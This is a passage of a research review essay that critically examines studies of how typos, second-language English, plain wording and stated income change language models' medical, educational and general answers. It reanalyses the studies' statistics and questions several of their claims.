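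Most of these results look like fragility. Exclamation marks and a swapped gender don't indicate how well a patient writes, yet they reduced care more than typos did. Gourabathina and colleagues also attribute the disparities to "overall brittleness in the model's behavior" and caution that no particular change will reliably push the results one way. Fragility doesn't explain the fall in recommended visits as well, because that fall is consistent. But the gender swap, which changed men to women as well as women to men, lowered visits about as much as lower case did, so the fall probably wasn't caused by a bias against people who write badly.

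After most of the changes, the models were more likely to wrongly discourage women than men from visiting a clinic, and extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for women. The study didn't make the same comparison between richer and poorer patients, so it can't show whether the same typo harms poor patients more.

The researchers also tested diagnosis, using 1,333 cases written in the style of medical exams. The models diagnosed each case from the written description, from a conversation of one or several questions, or from a summary of the longer conversation. GPT-4 played both doctor and patient in the conversations. The researchers left out the uncertain and colourful versions because clinicians, not patients, had written the cases. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

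| Change to the case | Written description | One question | Several questions | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | −7.7 | −7.7 | −7.4 | −7.6 |
| Gender removed | −8.5 | −7.4 | −7.3 | −7.6 |
| Exclamation marks | −5.2 | −5.8 | −7.6 | −6.4 |
| Typos | −7.0 | −7.3 | −6.5 | −7.5 |
| Extra spaces | −8.7 | −6.7 | −9.1 | −7.8 |
| Lower case | −7.7 | −6.3 | −7.2 | −6.6 |
| Capitals | −8.0 | −6.9 | −8.0 | −7.0 |

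Accuracy fell by about 7 points on average, and typos lowered it no more than swapping the patient's gender did. This is strong evidence against a special penalty for typos, but it is strange that seven very different changes had nearly the same effect. Many of the cases come from a public set of exam questions, so memorisation may be part of the reason, as it may be for the reasoning problems in ReDial. It is also unclear how many typos remained in the conversations. If the researchers added them to the case description first, GPT-4 may have corrected the spelling when it played the patient.

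The average loss was 7.5 points with the written description and 7.6 with several questions. These figures don't support the view, presented by both the paper and MIT News, that the problem is worse in conversation. Comparing these results with the earlier test of advice doesn't support it either, because that test measured something else.

Another weakness is that the study relies heavily on Llama 3 8B, a small model that wrote the gender, uncertain and colourful versions, labelled the advice in every reply, and was one of the four models tested. The researchers checked its work by hand, but some labels must have been judgement calls. A reply might tell the patient to rest at home and see a doctor if the rash spreads, which is hard to label as yes or no. Repeated runs account for random labelling mistakes, but not for those caused by colourful messages getting chattier replies that are harder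 to label.

Llama's rewriting may also have changed the evidence in the messages. "I think I've developed a rash" is a weaker report than "I've developed a rash", so different advice isn't necessarily a fault. The typos don't have this problem, because a simple program added them.

The study is good evidence that these older models gave inconsistent medical advice to people who misspell, but only weak evidence that misspelling got patients sent home. Typos could do more harm in other tasks where the answer depends on reading every word correctly.

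### Comparing models with medical students

The models' sensitivity to how a message is written would matter less if doctors were swayed just as easily. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 36 medical students, asking both the same three questions about home care, visits and resources. The questions were about 800 texts made from 200 original cases. Some texts changed the patient's gender or used an uncertain or colourful tone, and others were AI-generated conversations or summaries. Three students judged each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case.

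On average, the students recommended home care about 37 percentage points more often than the models did. The models hardly ever recommended it and nearly always recommended a test or referral. In this study, the models had to answer each question with yes or no, while in the earlier one they wrote advice in their own words. The question format therefore seems to strongly affect whether a model looks too cautious or too relaxed.

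The researchers conclude that changes in gender and tone influence models more than people. They base this on mutual information, which measures how much the answer to the original text helps to predict the answer to the altered one. The students scored higher than the models on nearly every comparison, which the researchers take to mean that the students' decisions were steadier.

However, mutual information is a poor measure of steadiness when nearly all the answers are the same. A model that rejects home care in all 100 cases, both before and after the change, never changes its answer, but its mutual information is zero because there is no variation to predict. Students who recommend home care in half the cases and keep their answer 80% of the time would score about 0.28 bits, despite changing 20 answers. Since the models nearly always gave the same answer on home care and on resources,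 their low scores on those questions don't show that they were less steady.

When the students read a summary of an AI-generated conversation instead of the original case, they recommended home care over 30% more and resources 20% less, while the models' average recommendations hardly changed. The summaries may have left out important symptoms. If so, a patient could lose care because of how software condensed the message, even if a human made the final decision.

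MIT News reports that the same changes don't affect the accuracy of human clinicians, apparently referring to this follow-up work. But its participants were students, and Gourabathina and colleagues didn't score anyone's accuracy. They also left out typos, so we can't tell from the comparison whether a doctor would handle a misspelled message better than a model does.

### Plain wording and missing information

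Newer studies have moved from typos to how patients phrase a question and how much they tell the model. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked whether a treatment worked. It phrased some questions positively ("How effective is X for Y?") and others negatively ("How ineffective is X for Y?"), with the same evidence each time.

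Two replies to the same positively worded question reached the same conclusion 76.2% of the time, while a reply to the positive version agreed with a reply to the negative version 72.0% of the time. The framing therefore affected the conclusions, but much less than the ordinary inconsistency between repeated runs did. The gap was wider in conversations where the user kept pressing the same view, at 78.4% versus 70.7%.

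Plain language made no significant difference to these rates. For repeated positive questions, agreement was 75.5% in plain wording and 76.1% in technical wording. This shows that plain questions didn't make the models less consistent, but the answers could still have been worse. The models were also given the relevant evidence, whereas a chatbot that has to search for it might find different sources for a patient who writes "womb cancer" than for one who writes "uterine carcinosarcoma".

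In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) did compare the quality of the answers. They reworded 60 low-risk health questions, in English and Chinese, to be formal or colloquial and, separately, to suggest high or low health literacy (familiarity with medical terms and ideas). They tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a smaller GPT model scored the replies against a checklist for each question.

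Low-literacy wording made replies leave out slightly more of what a patient would need to judge the situation. The difference was 0.117 points on a five-point scale, in the same direction for all five models. Colloquial wording had no significant effect on this score, and it made replies very slightly better at giving practical next steps. Two medically trained researchers checked 230 replies and found no factual errors.

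Some of that thinness may be a fair response to the question. The high-literacy version of one prompt asks for a vaccine's "mechanism of immune protection", while a low-literacy version asks "how does it help protect the body?" The second question invites a simpler answer, but the researchers scored both against the same checklist. All the questions were also correctly spelled and clearly worded, so the study tested the effect of vocabulary more than of weak writing.

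The gap was much larger when the model had to draw the facts out of the patient. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,387 medical exam cases into consultations between a model acting as doctor and another acting as patient. The simulated patient's education, English, mood or job changed while the medical record stayed the same. Across fifteen doctor models, diagnosis was about 7 to 8 points less accurate for patients with the lowest education than for those with the highest. This is a large difference, given that even the best model got only 42% of cases right overall. Accuracy was also lower for patients who spoke broken English, and lower for manual workers than for professionals.

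Those patients differed in what they disclosed as well as how they wrote. The instructions for the most educated patient, who had medical training, asked for replies of five to eight sentences and allowed the patient to suggest a diagnosis. The manual worker's instructions were to worry about lost wages and to "minimize symptoms" that didn't affect work. A patient who plays down a pain gives any doctor less information, and *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* cites earlier work in which reassurance from family or friends shifted models' recommendations towards less urgent care. Part of the gap therefore comes from missing information rather than from fragility or a bias against the patient's English.

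In one example, a patient with heart failure and low health literacy talks about eating too much salt, and the model settles on a stomach complaint. A more articulate patient with the same illness mentions rapid weight gain and swelling, so the model asks the question that leads to the right diagnosis. A good doctor would try to get the same facts from both patients, but the models obtained only 10 to 37% of the information in the records. On 60 difficult cases, junior doctors questioning the same kind of simulated patient were right 48% of the time and needed fewer questions than the five models in that comparison, which were right 27% of the time.

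## Which features of weak written English lower answer quality

The simulated patients with little education got worse diagnoses, but they differed from the others in grammar, vocabulary and what they chose to mention, so it was unclear which differences were responsible. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens of the University of Michigan tried to separate such features. They produced versions of real chatbot requests in better and worse English and compared the replies of 34 open-weight models. They added nothing about the user's schooling, income or nationality, so the writing was the only cue.

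### Five parts of fluency

The requests came from two public collections of chatbot conversations. The researchers kept five kinds of writing task: arguments and summaries, editing, personal messages, translation and fiction. They then had a language model translate Chinese requests into English at set levels of skill. The resulting dataset, FABLE, contains 190,911 English prompts.

The levels come from a marking scheme for learners' essays published in 1981. It scores a text from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent) on five features:

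| Feature | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Content | Relevance and how far the ideas are developed |
| Organisation | Order of ideas, coherence and paragraphs |
| Vocabulary | Range and choice of words |
| Language use | Grammar and sentence construction |
| Mechanics | Spelling, punctuation, capitals and formatting |

Each feature had its own level, so a prompt could combine good spelling with poor organisation. In one example, the user wants help answering an email about Chinese food. The weakest version begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate", while in the best version the friend is "inquiring about relevant information". Both ask for about 120 words that introduce the food and recommend one dish with a reason.

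All 34 models answered the same 5,000 prompts, and one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, also scored every reply from 1 to 5 for overall quality. This judge saw a good translation of the request instead of the weak version, so it scored how well each reply served what the user wanted. On 100 replies, its scores correlated at 0.55 with the average of two human raters. Individual scores are therefore rough, but random errors should mostly average out over 170,000 replies.

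### How far quality falls

A prompt that scored one point higher on one feature got a reply that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. For comparison, a model ten times larger gave replies that scored about 0.21 points higher. Content and mechanics mattered more than vocabulary and grammar. Organisation scores were so closely correlated with scores on the other features that the researchers left organisation out of this estimate.

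Each slope looks small because it covers one step on one feature. The four must add up to between 0.26 and 0.46 points, so making a prompt one level worse on all four features lowers reply quality more than switching to a model a tenth of the size. If the slopes hold over the whole scale, the least fluent prompts would get replies 0.8 to 1.4 points worse than the most fluent ones. That would be a large gap on a five-point scale, but it is an extrapolation, and few real users would be at the extreme on every feature at once.

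The effect of content is the hardest to interpret. For the lowest level, the researchers told the translating model to make the ideas "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate". A user who writes like that asks for less, and a judge who sees the full request will mark the reply down for omitting what the user never mentioned. But the instruction may not have removed much. People who checked 100 translations gave them an average of 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, and those with a low content level did no worse than the rest. If so, much of the variation in content probably comes from the original requests, some of which must have had little content in Chinese too. Users who give a chatbot less information will tend to get less help, however good their English is.

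Mechanics is safer evidence because spelling and punctuation mistakes usually don't change what the user is asking for. The paper concludes that surface mistakes lower answer quality less than problems with vocabulary and structure do, but this is hard to reconcile with its own estimates, in which mechanics is one of the two features that matter most.

The researchers also compared pairs of different requests with similar intent. Content, vocabulary and mechanics still helped, organisation made almost no difference, and better grammar went with worse replies. This comparison used only three models, none of them among the 34. The effects also varied by task. Spelling and grammar mattered little when the user wanted a translation, and when the user asked for fiction, a richer vocabulary in the request went with worse stories.

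### What models copy from the user

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens ran a grammar checker on the replies and found no systematic increase in errors for weaker prompts. A user who misspells a request for an email will normally get a correctly spelled email. But when a judging model scored the replies on the same five features as the prompts, prompts with better content, organisation and vocabulary tended to get replies that scored higher on those features. Someone who wants a better cover letter than they could write themselves, but asks for it in plain, disorganised English, may therefore get a plainer and less organised letter.

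The evidence that models copy users' structure and vocabulary is weaker than the evidence that they don't copy spelling. It comes from the same three models as the matched pairs, although the abstract's wording suggests all 34. The estimate didn't control for length, and a detailed request tends to get a detailed reply from anyone. When users ask a chatbot to edit their text, the reply should also keep much of their structure. Better grammar and spelling in the prompt were associated with lower-scoring replies, which copying can't explain.

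Models also mirror users whose English isn't weak. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) took conversations from film scripts, radio interviews and a set of everyday dialogues, and had 16 models replace one of the speakers. They compared the line before each reply with the model's reply, the human speaker's original line and a line picked at random. For lines of length *a* and *b*, they scored similarity in length as 1 − |*a* − *b*|/(*a* + *b*), so a 30-word reply to a 20-word message scores 0.8.

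In most cases, the models matched the previous speaker more closely than the random lines did. They often copied more than the human speaker did, matching length more closely in 62.5% of cases and reusing more of the other person's words in 79.2%. Models trained only on large amounts of text generally copied more than those also trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are. Larger models copied slightly less, but the difference was not significant.

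Some mirroring is therefore normal in conversation, and a chatbot can mirror a weak writer without having judged that person to be poor or uneducated. But these conversations contained few requests for help, so we can't tell from them when mirroring harms the user. Harm seems most likely in the tasks that FABLE covers, where the chatbot writes something for the user to send to somebody else.

### Second-language English with typos

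Many people who write in a second language also make typing mistakes. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, tested the two together. They rewrote standard English prompts as beginners with eight different first languages might write them, and then added typos at rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. They tested four models on six benchmarks. These are the percentages of correct answers on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, with the second-language results averaged over the eight first languages:

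| Model | Standard English | Heavy typos (70%) | Second-language English | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 80.8 | 70.4 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 77.3 | 67.2 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2 | 62.6 | 56.4 | 50.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.2 | 50.1 | 48.6 | 42.2 |

Typos and second-language English together lowered every model's scores more than either did alone. ChatGPT-5.2 lost 4.9 points from typos, 15.3 from second-language English and 19.7 from both, which is close to the sum of the separate losses. The paper's text reports a much larger overlap between the two losses for this model, but its printed scores don't support that.

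Typos and second-language English together lowered Llama-3-8B's score by far less than the sum of their separate effects. Some overlap is natural, because a model can't lose the same question twice. But the lightest typos lowered Llama's score by 10.5 points in standard English and only about one point in second-language English, so its score on standard English without typos may be unusually high for some other reason. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the combined loss was on average roughly the sum of the two separate losses. On HellaSwag, a test of predicting how a description continues, it was slightly smaller than the sum.

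Results were more mixed when models had to write a reply instead of choosing an answer. In judged conversations, combining second-language English with typos lowered scores for ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek by more than the sum of the two separate effects. The drop was smaller than that sum for Qwen and about equal to it for Llama. On IFEval, which uses fixed rules to check whether a reply follows its instructions, typos lowered scores more than second-language English did. ChatGPT-5.2's score fell from 78.4% to 64.3% with second-language English and to 52.9% with heavy typos. DeepSeek's score barely changed with second-language English, going from 74.7% to 74.1%, but fell to 55.5% with typos. Yet on AlpacaFarm, where a judge compares the reply with a sample answer, heavy typos lowered ChatGPT-5.2's score by only about one point, while second-language English lowered it by 6.4.

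Part of the loss on IFEval may be an artefact of the scoring. If a typo alters a word that the reply must contain, the model can follow the instruction it received and still fail the check. Also, hardly anyone types as badly as the highest typo rate implies.

### Did the rewriting remove information?

The second-language prompts came from *Trans-EnV*, a tool by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025). One model replaces advanced words with simpler ones and then adds grammatical errors typical of learners with a particular first language. A second model is meant to reject any change that alters the meaning, but human reviewers found that about one in six of the changes it accepted had done so.

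One of the published examples is a maths problem that begins "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert". After two changes, it reads "Joe has twice many car Robert", and in the next sentence Joe sells "20% this one". A patient teacher might understand the altered version, or might have to ask what it meant.

The tool's test results suggest that many questions became unanswerable. The seven models that Lee and colleagues tested solved 91% to 96% of the original GSM8K problems. On the beginner-level versions, six of the seven scored between 75% and 77%, whatever their strength. If the grammar only made the problems harder to understand, better models should have lost less. Their similar scores suggest that in roughly a quarter of the problems, the expected answer no longer followed from the text. On WinoGrande, where each question has two options, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 91.1% to 44.6%. Poor comprehension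 alone should have lowered its score only to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing, so the rewriting must have spoiled some of the questions.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern. Second-language English lowered every model's GSM8K score by 19 to 22 points, while heavy typos lowered the strongest models' scores by 5 to 7 points and the weaker models' by up to 19. Scores fell most with errors typical of Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese speakers, followed by Russian speakers. Of the eight languages, only these four have both missing subjects and missing prepositions in the tool's list of typical errors, and a maths problem can depend on such words. The missing words seem at least as good an explanation as the one Lee and colleagues suggest, which is that models do worse with some learners' English because they have seen less text in those learners' first languages.

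The gap is much smaller when real people write the prompts. For *Native Design Bias* (2024), Reusens, Borchert and colleagues had 124 native and non-native speakers write 12,519 prompts for ten kinds of task. On tasks with a correct answer, GPT-4o scored 94% for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers. It was better at guessing the star rating a food reviewer intended when the reviewer was a non-native speaker (84% against 77%), because it often read native speakers' reviews as more positive than intended.

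Most of these writers rated their English as advanced, so a one-point gap is weak evidence about beginners. The gap for beginners is probably between that and the 15 points that ChatGPT-5.2 lost on MMLU. Telling a model that the user was non-native could do more harm than the writing itself. It cut Claude 3 Sonnet's score to 63%, partly because the model sometimes replied in Spanish, French or Indonesian.

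### Medical questions in plainer words

*Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) varied vocabulary and style rather than grammatical errors. GPT-5.5 rewrote multiple-choice medical exam questions from MedQA as three kinds of user might ask them. The low-literacy version used simple, common words and could be a little vague, the everyday version was conversational, and the educated version was precise and kept some technical terms. A fourth version, called "prompt engineer", put instructions to reason systematically before the original question. GPT-5.4-mini then answered all four versions.

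The remedy they tried, the Prompt Equity Transformer, is another model that rewrites each request before the answering model sees it. It turned "3 HIV medicines" into "three-drug antiretroviral regimen", for example, and sorted a long account of an illness under headings such as history and current medications. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Version of the question | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
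|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.6 | not reported |
| Low literacy | 82.4 | 83.4 |
| Everyday | 82.7 | 83.8 |
| Educated | 82.9 | 83.6 |
| Prompt engineer | 83.4 | 83.9 |

Before the remedy, the low-literacy version scored half a point below the educated one. That difference is not significant, since the true difference could plausibly be anything from 1.9 points in favour of the educated version to 1.0 point in favour of the low-literacy one. The only significant difference in the ten comparisons between versions was the one-point gap between the low-literacy version and the prompt engineer's. But the prompt engineer's version also contained advice on how to reason, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of plain writing.

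Jin and colleagues also propose an equity score, 1 − *σ*/*μ*, where *μ* is the average accuracy over the versions and *σ* is the standard deviation. A score of 1 means equal accuracy for everyone, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.9959. But the score is not very sensitive. It would still be about 0.90 if the model answered 90% of questions correctly for three groups and 70% for a fourth.

The remedy halved the one-point gap and narrowed the gap between the low-literacy and educated versions from 0.5 to 0.2 points. It also raised accuracy for every version, so low-literacy users ended up with the accuracy that prompt engineers had before the remedy. The paper presents the lack of significant differences afterwards as a success, but the uncertainty around the remaining half-point gap is wide enough to include the original one-point gap. The remedy also adds guidance on reasoning, which may explain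 the improvement better than cleaner wording does. A fair test would add the same guidance to the low-literacy questions without rewording them.

The rewritten questions probably kept most of the information needed to answer them. The researchers told GPT-5.5 to preserve every symptom, diagnosis and answer choice. They don't report checking that it did, but GPT-5.4-mini scored only 0.2 points lower on the low-literacy version than on the original. That small gap is weaker evidence if GPT-5.4-mini had memorised some of the answers, which is possible because MedQA is public.

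This is also a mild test of low literacy because it keeps all the facts. Real patients may leave some out, as the simulated ones did, and rewording can't restore a symptom the patient never mentioned. A rewriting model might even make things worse by guessing what a vague message means, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it could drop details or add interpretations.

### Why the findings conflict

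FABLE suggests that vocabulary affects the quality of replies, while *Prompt Privilege* finds no significant difference between plain and educated wording. Differences in scoring probably explain much of this disagreement. In a multiple-choice test, a model gets full marks for the right letter however thin its explanation would have been, whereas FABLE's judge could deduct points for missing detail. The earlier test of low-risk health questions, which also scored whole replies, likewise found a small loss of useful content with low-literacy wording.

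Studies also disagree about whether spelling or phrasing does more harm. Liu and colleagues found that second-language phrasing did more harm on exam questions and typos did more on instructions. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) looked only at instructions. They gave six models translation requests with errors added to the request but not to the text to be translated. Spelling errors lowered the scores most, while a learner's simple or awkward phrasing made little difference and sometimes helped.

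Much of this loss would hardly matter to a person, because the translations usually stayed about the same. The models more often added explanations or a phrase such as "here is your translation", and automatic scoring penalises the extra text. Most models could even translate after an instruction that began "Reaajaky fgo trormm", because the names of the two languages and the source text were still legible. The choice of instruction also mattered more than most of the errors in it, so learning to ask well may help a user more than spelling correctly.

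These results are consistent with each other if the harm from an error depends on whether the model can work out the meaning from the rest of the prompt. A garbled "translate this" does little harm because the rest of the prompt makes the task obvious. When a maths problem has a missing preposition or a misspelled number, the rest of the prompt may not show what was meant.

### Do stronger or newer models have smaller gaps?

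Stronger models often lose less from typos, but not always. ChatGPT-5.2 lost less than the small models that Liu and colleagues tested on exam questions and maths, but more than any of them on IFEval. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear link between a model's size and its resistance to typos, and some of the smallest models scored slightly higher with typos than without. In the study with real writers, the larger model from each of two companies was more sensitive to the difference between native and non-native prompts, though the differences were tiny.

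The most direct comparison of model generations is in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, where Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one letter in a tenth of the words, either by hitting a neighbouring key or by swapping two letters. These are average percentages of correct answers over four benchmarks:

| Model | No typos | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
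| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |

With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 lost about as much as GPT-4o had. With reasoning on, it lost more. This is surprising, because a model that works through a problem has more chances to recover from a typo. The difference between the two settings is uncertain, since the commercial models answered only 100 questions from each benchmark. But these results show no sign that the problem has gone away in newer models, even with as much misspelling as many people produce on a phone.

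Zhu and colleagues found that misspellings lower accuracy partly by changing how models split text into chunks. A familiar word such as "explains" may be a single chunk, but "expkains" breaks into unusual fragments. These fragments get a disproportionate share of the model's attention, the weighting that sets how much each part of the prompt affects the answer. In a test on maths problems, the researchers replaced the chunks and attention weights with those from the correctly spelled prompt. This recovered between 45% and 71% of the lost accuracy in three of four models, but restoring the weights alone mostly made answers worse.

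This may help explain why running the prompt through a spellchecker, or having a model repair it first, did not consistently restore accuracy. Many of the failures in maths involved numbers, and if a typo changed a digit, no reader could have recovered the original. Filler words such as "um" and "you know" did almost no harm, which suggests that untidy language is not a problem in itself.

Reasoning may not help with missing facts either. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) argue that legal benchmarks overstate how well models serve people without a lawyer, because experts have already selected and ordered the relevant facts in the benchmark questions. People without a lawyer are disproportionately poor, and in New York's eviction cases in 2013, 98% of tenants had none. Court officials say these litigants tend to leave out important information or bury it in a long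 story.

Lou and Shin cite research in which models silently filled in a missing detail 41.1% of the time instead of asking for it, as a good lawyer would. In other work they cite, training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer when they lacked the information. A tenant who forgets to mention when they moved out might therefore get a confident answer based on a date the model assumed.

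## Stated poverty in school and hospital cases

Most of the experiments so far changed how a person writes or how much schooling they mention, so the model could at most infer that the person was poor. In two studies, researchers stated the person's income in the prompt. One group asked models to explain mathematics and science problems to students, and the other asked what care emergency patients needed. Both groups' prompts describe the student or patient as a teacher or doctor might, so neither study shows what happens when users say they are poor themselves.

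### Explaining the same problem to rich and poor students

In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) described 100 Indian and 100 American students to four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each description was a string of labels for income (high, middle or low), college, home area, gender, disability, and caste or race. One example was "Black from Ivy League from Rural area Public school Male low-income".

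In the ranking task, the model received five worked problems of varying difficulty, in shuffled order, and had to pick the one that best suited the student. In the generation task, it wrote its own explanation of a problem from either a standard set of maths questions or the entrance exam for India's engineering colleges.

The researchers scored each choice from 1 to 5 by its difficulty. They scored the written explanations by averaging three readability formulas, which estimate the US school grade a reader needs to have reached. The best known of these is the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

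grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A higher reading grade reflects longer words and sentences, and doesn't measure whether the explanation is correct or complete. Readability formulas are also meant for prose. Equations contain few full stops, so a program may count several lines of arithmetic as one long sentence.

Income made a difference more often than any other trait. Gupta and colleagues found 34 significant differences between income levels, about a third of the 96 possible comparisons across three income levels, four models and eight tests per model. Nearly all of these differences presumably favoured richer students by giving them harder material.

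They report effect sizes from 0.21 to 0.81, though their appendix also lists one of 0.14. An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect size *d* means that a randomly drawn score for a high-income student is higher than one for a low-income student with probability Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no effect, the probability would be 50%.

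| Model and task | Students | Effect size | High-income student gets the harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini explains maths questions | American | 0.14 | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini explains exam questions | Indian | 0.21 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini explains exam questions | American | 0.30 | 58% |
| GPT-4o explains maths questions | Indian | 0.42 | 62% |
| Qwen picks a maths problem | Indian | 0.81 | 72% |

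On the exam questions, GPT-4o-mini's explanations averaged a reading level of grade 11.11 for high-income Indian students and 10.68 for low-income ones. That gap of 0.43 grades on the Flesch-Kincaid formula is about one extra word per sentence, or one extra syllable every 27 words, so hardly any student would notice it. Qwen's gaps were larger, and its explanations for low-income Americans were up to 0.9 grades below its average for all American students.

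The percentages may understate how regular the pattern is. Much of the variation in grade level comes from the problems, since some need longer words than others. If the researchers had compared explanations of the same problem, the high-income student might have received the harder one more consistently.

The largest effect, 0.81, comes from the least realistic task. In half of the ranking trials, the prompt told the model that it was teaching the student, and in the other half that it *was* the student, choosing for itself. The 0.81 comes from the student role, which invites a model to act the part, much as Claude 3 Opus seems to have done with Jimmy's biography. The paper says that the role made little difference, but its appendix shows a gap for Qwen. When Qwen played the student, its choices for high-income students were 0.45 levels above average for Indians and 0.83 for Americans, compared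 with 0.25 and 0.42 when it played the teacher.

The claim that income mattered in every model and context also looks too strong. In three of GPT-OSS-20B's four generation tests, no income group's explanations were more than 0.05 grades from the average. The descriptions also combined many traits, so some of the apparent effect of income could come from other labels that happened to go with it. The researchers partly addressed this by also varying one trait at a time, and the income groups still differed in the same direction.

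Low income had a larger effect in combination with other labels. GPT-4o-mini's explanations were 1.15 grades harder for high-income students at the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), India's most prestigious engineering colleges, than for low-income students at state colleges. The separate gaps were 0.43 for income and 0.34 for college, so the combined gap was larger than their sum. However, each combined group probably contained only about ten student profiles, which may have differed in other ways. The headline figure of 2.55 grades compares the most privileged and most marginalised profiles across all traits, so it is weak evidence about the effect of income.

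Race and caste mostly made no significant difference. This would fit the earlier suggestion that developers train models to be careful about race, if developers focus less on income.

### Emergency patients with and without money

In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 emergency cases. They presented each case once with no social label and 23 times with a label such as low-income, high-income, unemployed, homeless, Black or bisexual. Nine other models, including GPT-4o, answered four multiple-choice questions about each version: how urgent the case was, what tests the patient needed, whether to admit them, and whether they needed a mental health assessment.

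The final version of the study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an announcement from the researchers' institution, it used 1,000 cases and 32 backgrounds and collected over 1.7 million recommendations. It found the same pattern for income, with more CT and MRI scans for high-income patients and more advice to do no further tests for low-income ones. These are some of the changes that the 2024 version reports, compared with the unlabelled patient:

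| Label | Recommendation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| High income | More advanced tests | Up 7.4% (Qwen-2-72B), up 3.5% (Qwen-2-7B) |
| Low income | More advanced tests | Significant fall over the nine models combined |
| Homeless | Admission to hospital | Up 13.6% (Phi-3.5-mini), up 7.7% (Qwen-2-7B) |
| Homeless | Urgent treatment | Up 3.0% (Gemma-2-9B) |
| Homeless | Mental health assessment | Up 73.3% (GPT-4o), up 41% over all models |

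The first four rows appear to be changes in average scores. The 7.4% seems to correspond to 0.22 of a step on a four-step scale from no tests to advanced imaging, equivalent to 22 in every 100 high-income patients moving up one step, for example from an X-ray to a CT scan. The main text doesn't give the size of the fall among low-income patients or specify whether the mental health figures are relative increases or percentage points. The mental health figures are far larger than the others either way.

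UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary of the final version, says high-income patients were "far more likely" to be offered advanced scans. The 2024 figures suggest a smaller difference. Averaged over all 23 labels, the shift in tests was at most 1.2% of the scale in any one model, compared with up to 25% for mental health assessments.

The models gave homeless patients more care but low-income patients fewer tests, so poverty did not consistently reduce care. Some of the extra care for homeless patients may be sensible, since a doctor might well admit a homeless patient with pneumonia but send the same patient home if they had somewhere to rest. Ordering fewer tests because of low income is much harder to defend, because the models were asked what the patient needed, not what the patient could afford.

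The mental health referrals are also harder to defend. The researchers picked out cases in which at least five of the nine models recommended a mental health assessment only when a label was added, and two doctors found no medical reason for one. In one case, a weak 40-year-old with vomiting and diarrhoea got the recommendation if labelled unemployed or homeless. But the label "heterosexual", which isn't a sign of hardship, had the same effect, so some of the increase may come from mentioning any detail of a patient's private life. The gap in tests between high-income and low-income patients doesn't have this problem, because both groups had an income label.

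Omar and colleagues list the lack of repeated runs of the same case as a limitation. This matters less here than in studies that count every changed answer, because random changes in both directions mostly cancel out in an average over 500 cases. The researchers also tried to get GPT-4o to correct itself by questioning 40 of its mental health recommendations, and it withdrew 24. This is weaker evidence, because models often back down when challenged and the researchers report no comparison with medically justified recommendations.

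Results from other medical studies are mixed. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, tested ten models on cases from a stomach and bowel clinic. The odds of a mental health referral were 1.49 times as high for low-income patients, which would raise a referral rate of 20% to about 27%. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found that income and insurance affected the decisions of three Chinese models more often than education did, which is another reason not to substitute stated education for stated income.

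*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found no significant effect when patients mentioned problems with insurance, transport or getting time off work, but it had too few cases to rule one out. In one of its two comparisons, the true odds ratio could plausibly have been anything from 0.13 to 1.95. The chatbot also had to choose one of four levels of urgency, so the test couldn't show whether a patient without a car got useful advice about reaching a hospital.

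### When is a simpler reply a worse one?

Even a complete explanation does little for a student who can't follow it, and good teachers adjust to each student. Poorer students have had worse schooling on average, so a model that knows nothing else about a student might guess the right level slightly better by considering income. Gupta and colleagues accept that simpler English may help students whose English is limited, and they make no claim about which level teaches best. Their prompts also asked for an explanation that suited the student's "background and learning level" but described the student only with social labels, so a model that ignored the labels could not have followed the instruction.

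Income is a very weak guide to what a particular student knows. The IITs admit students through a highly competitive exam, so admission is much better evidence of ability in physics than family income is. Yet even among IIT students, those with low or middle incomes from disadvantaged castes got explanations about 0.9 grades simpler than their richer, higher-caste peers did.

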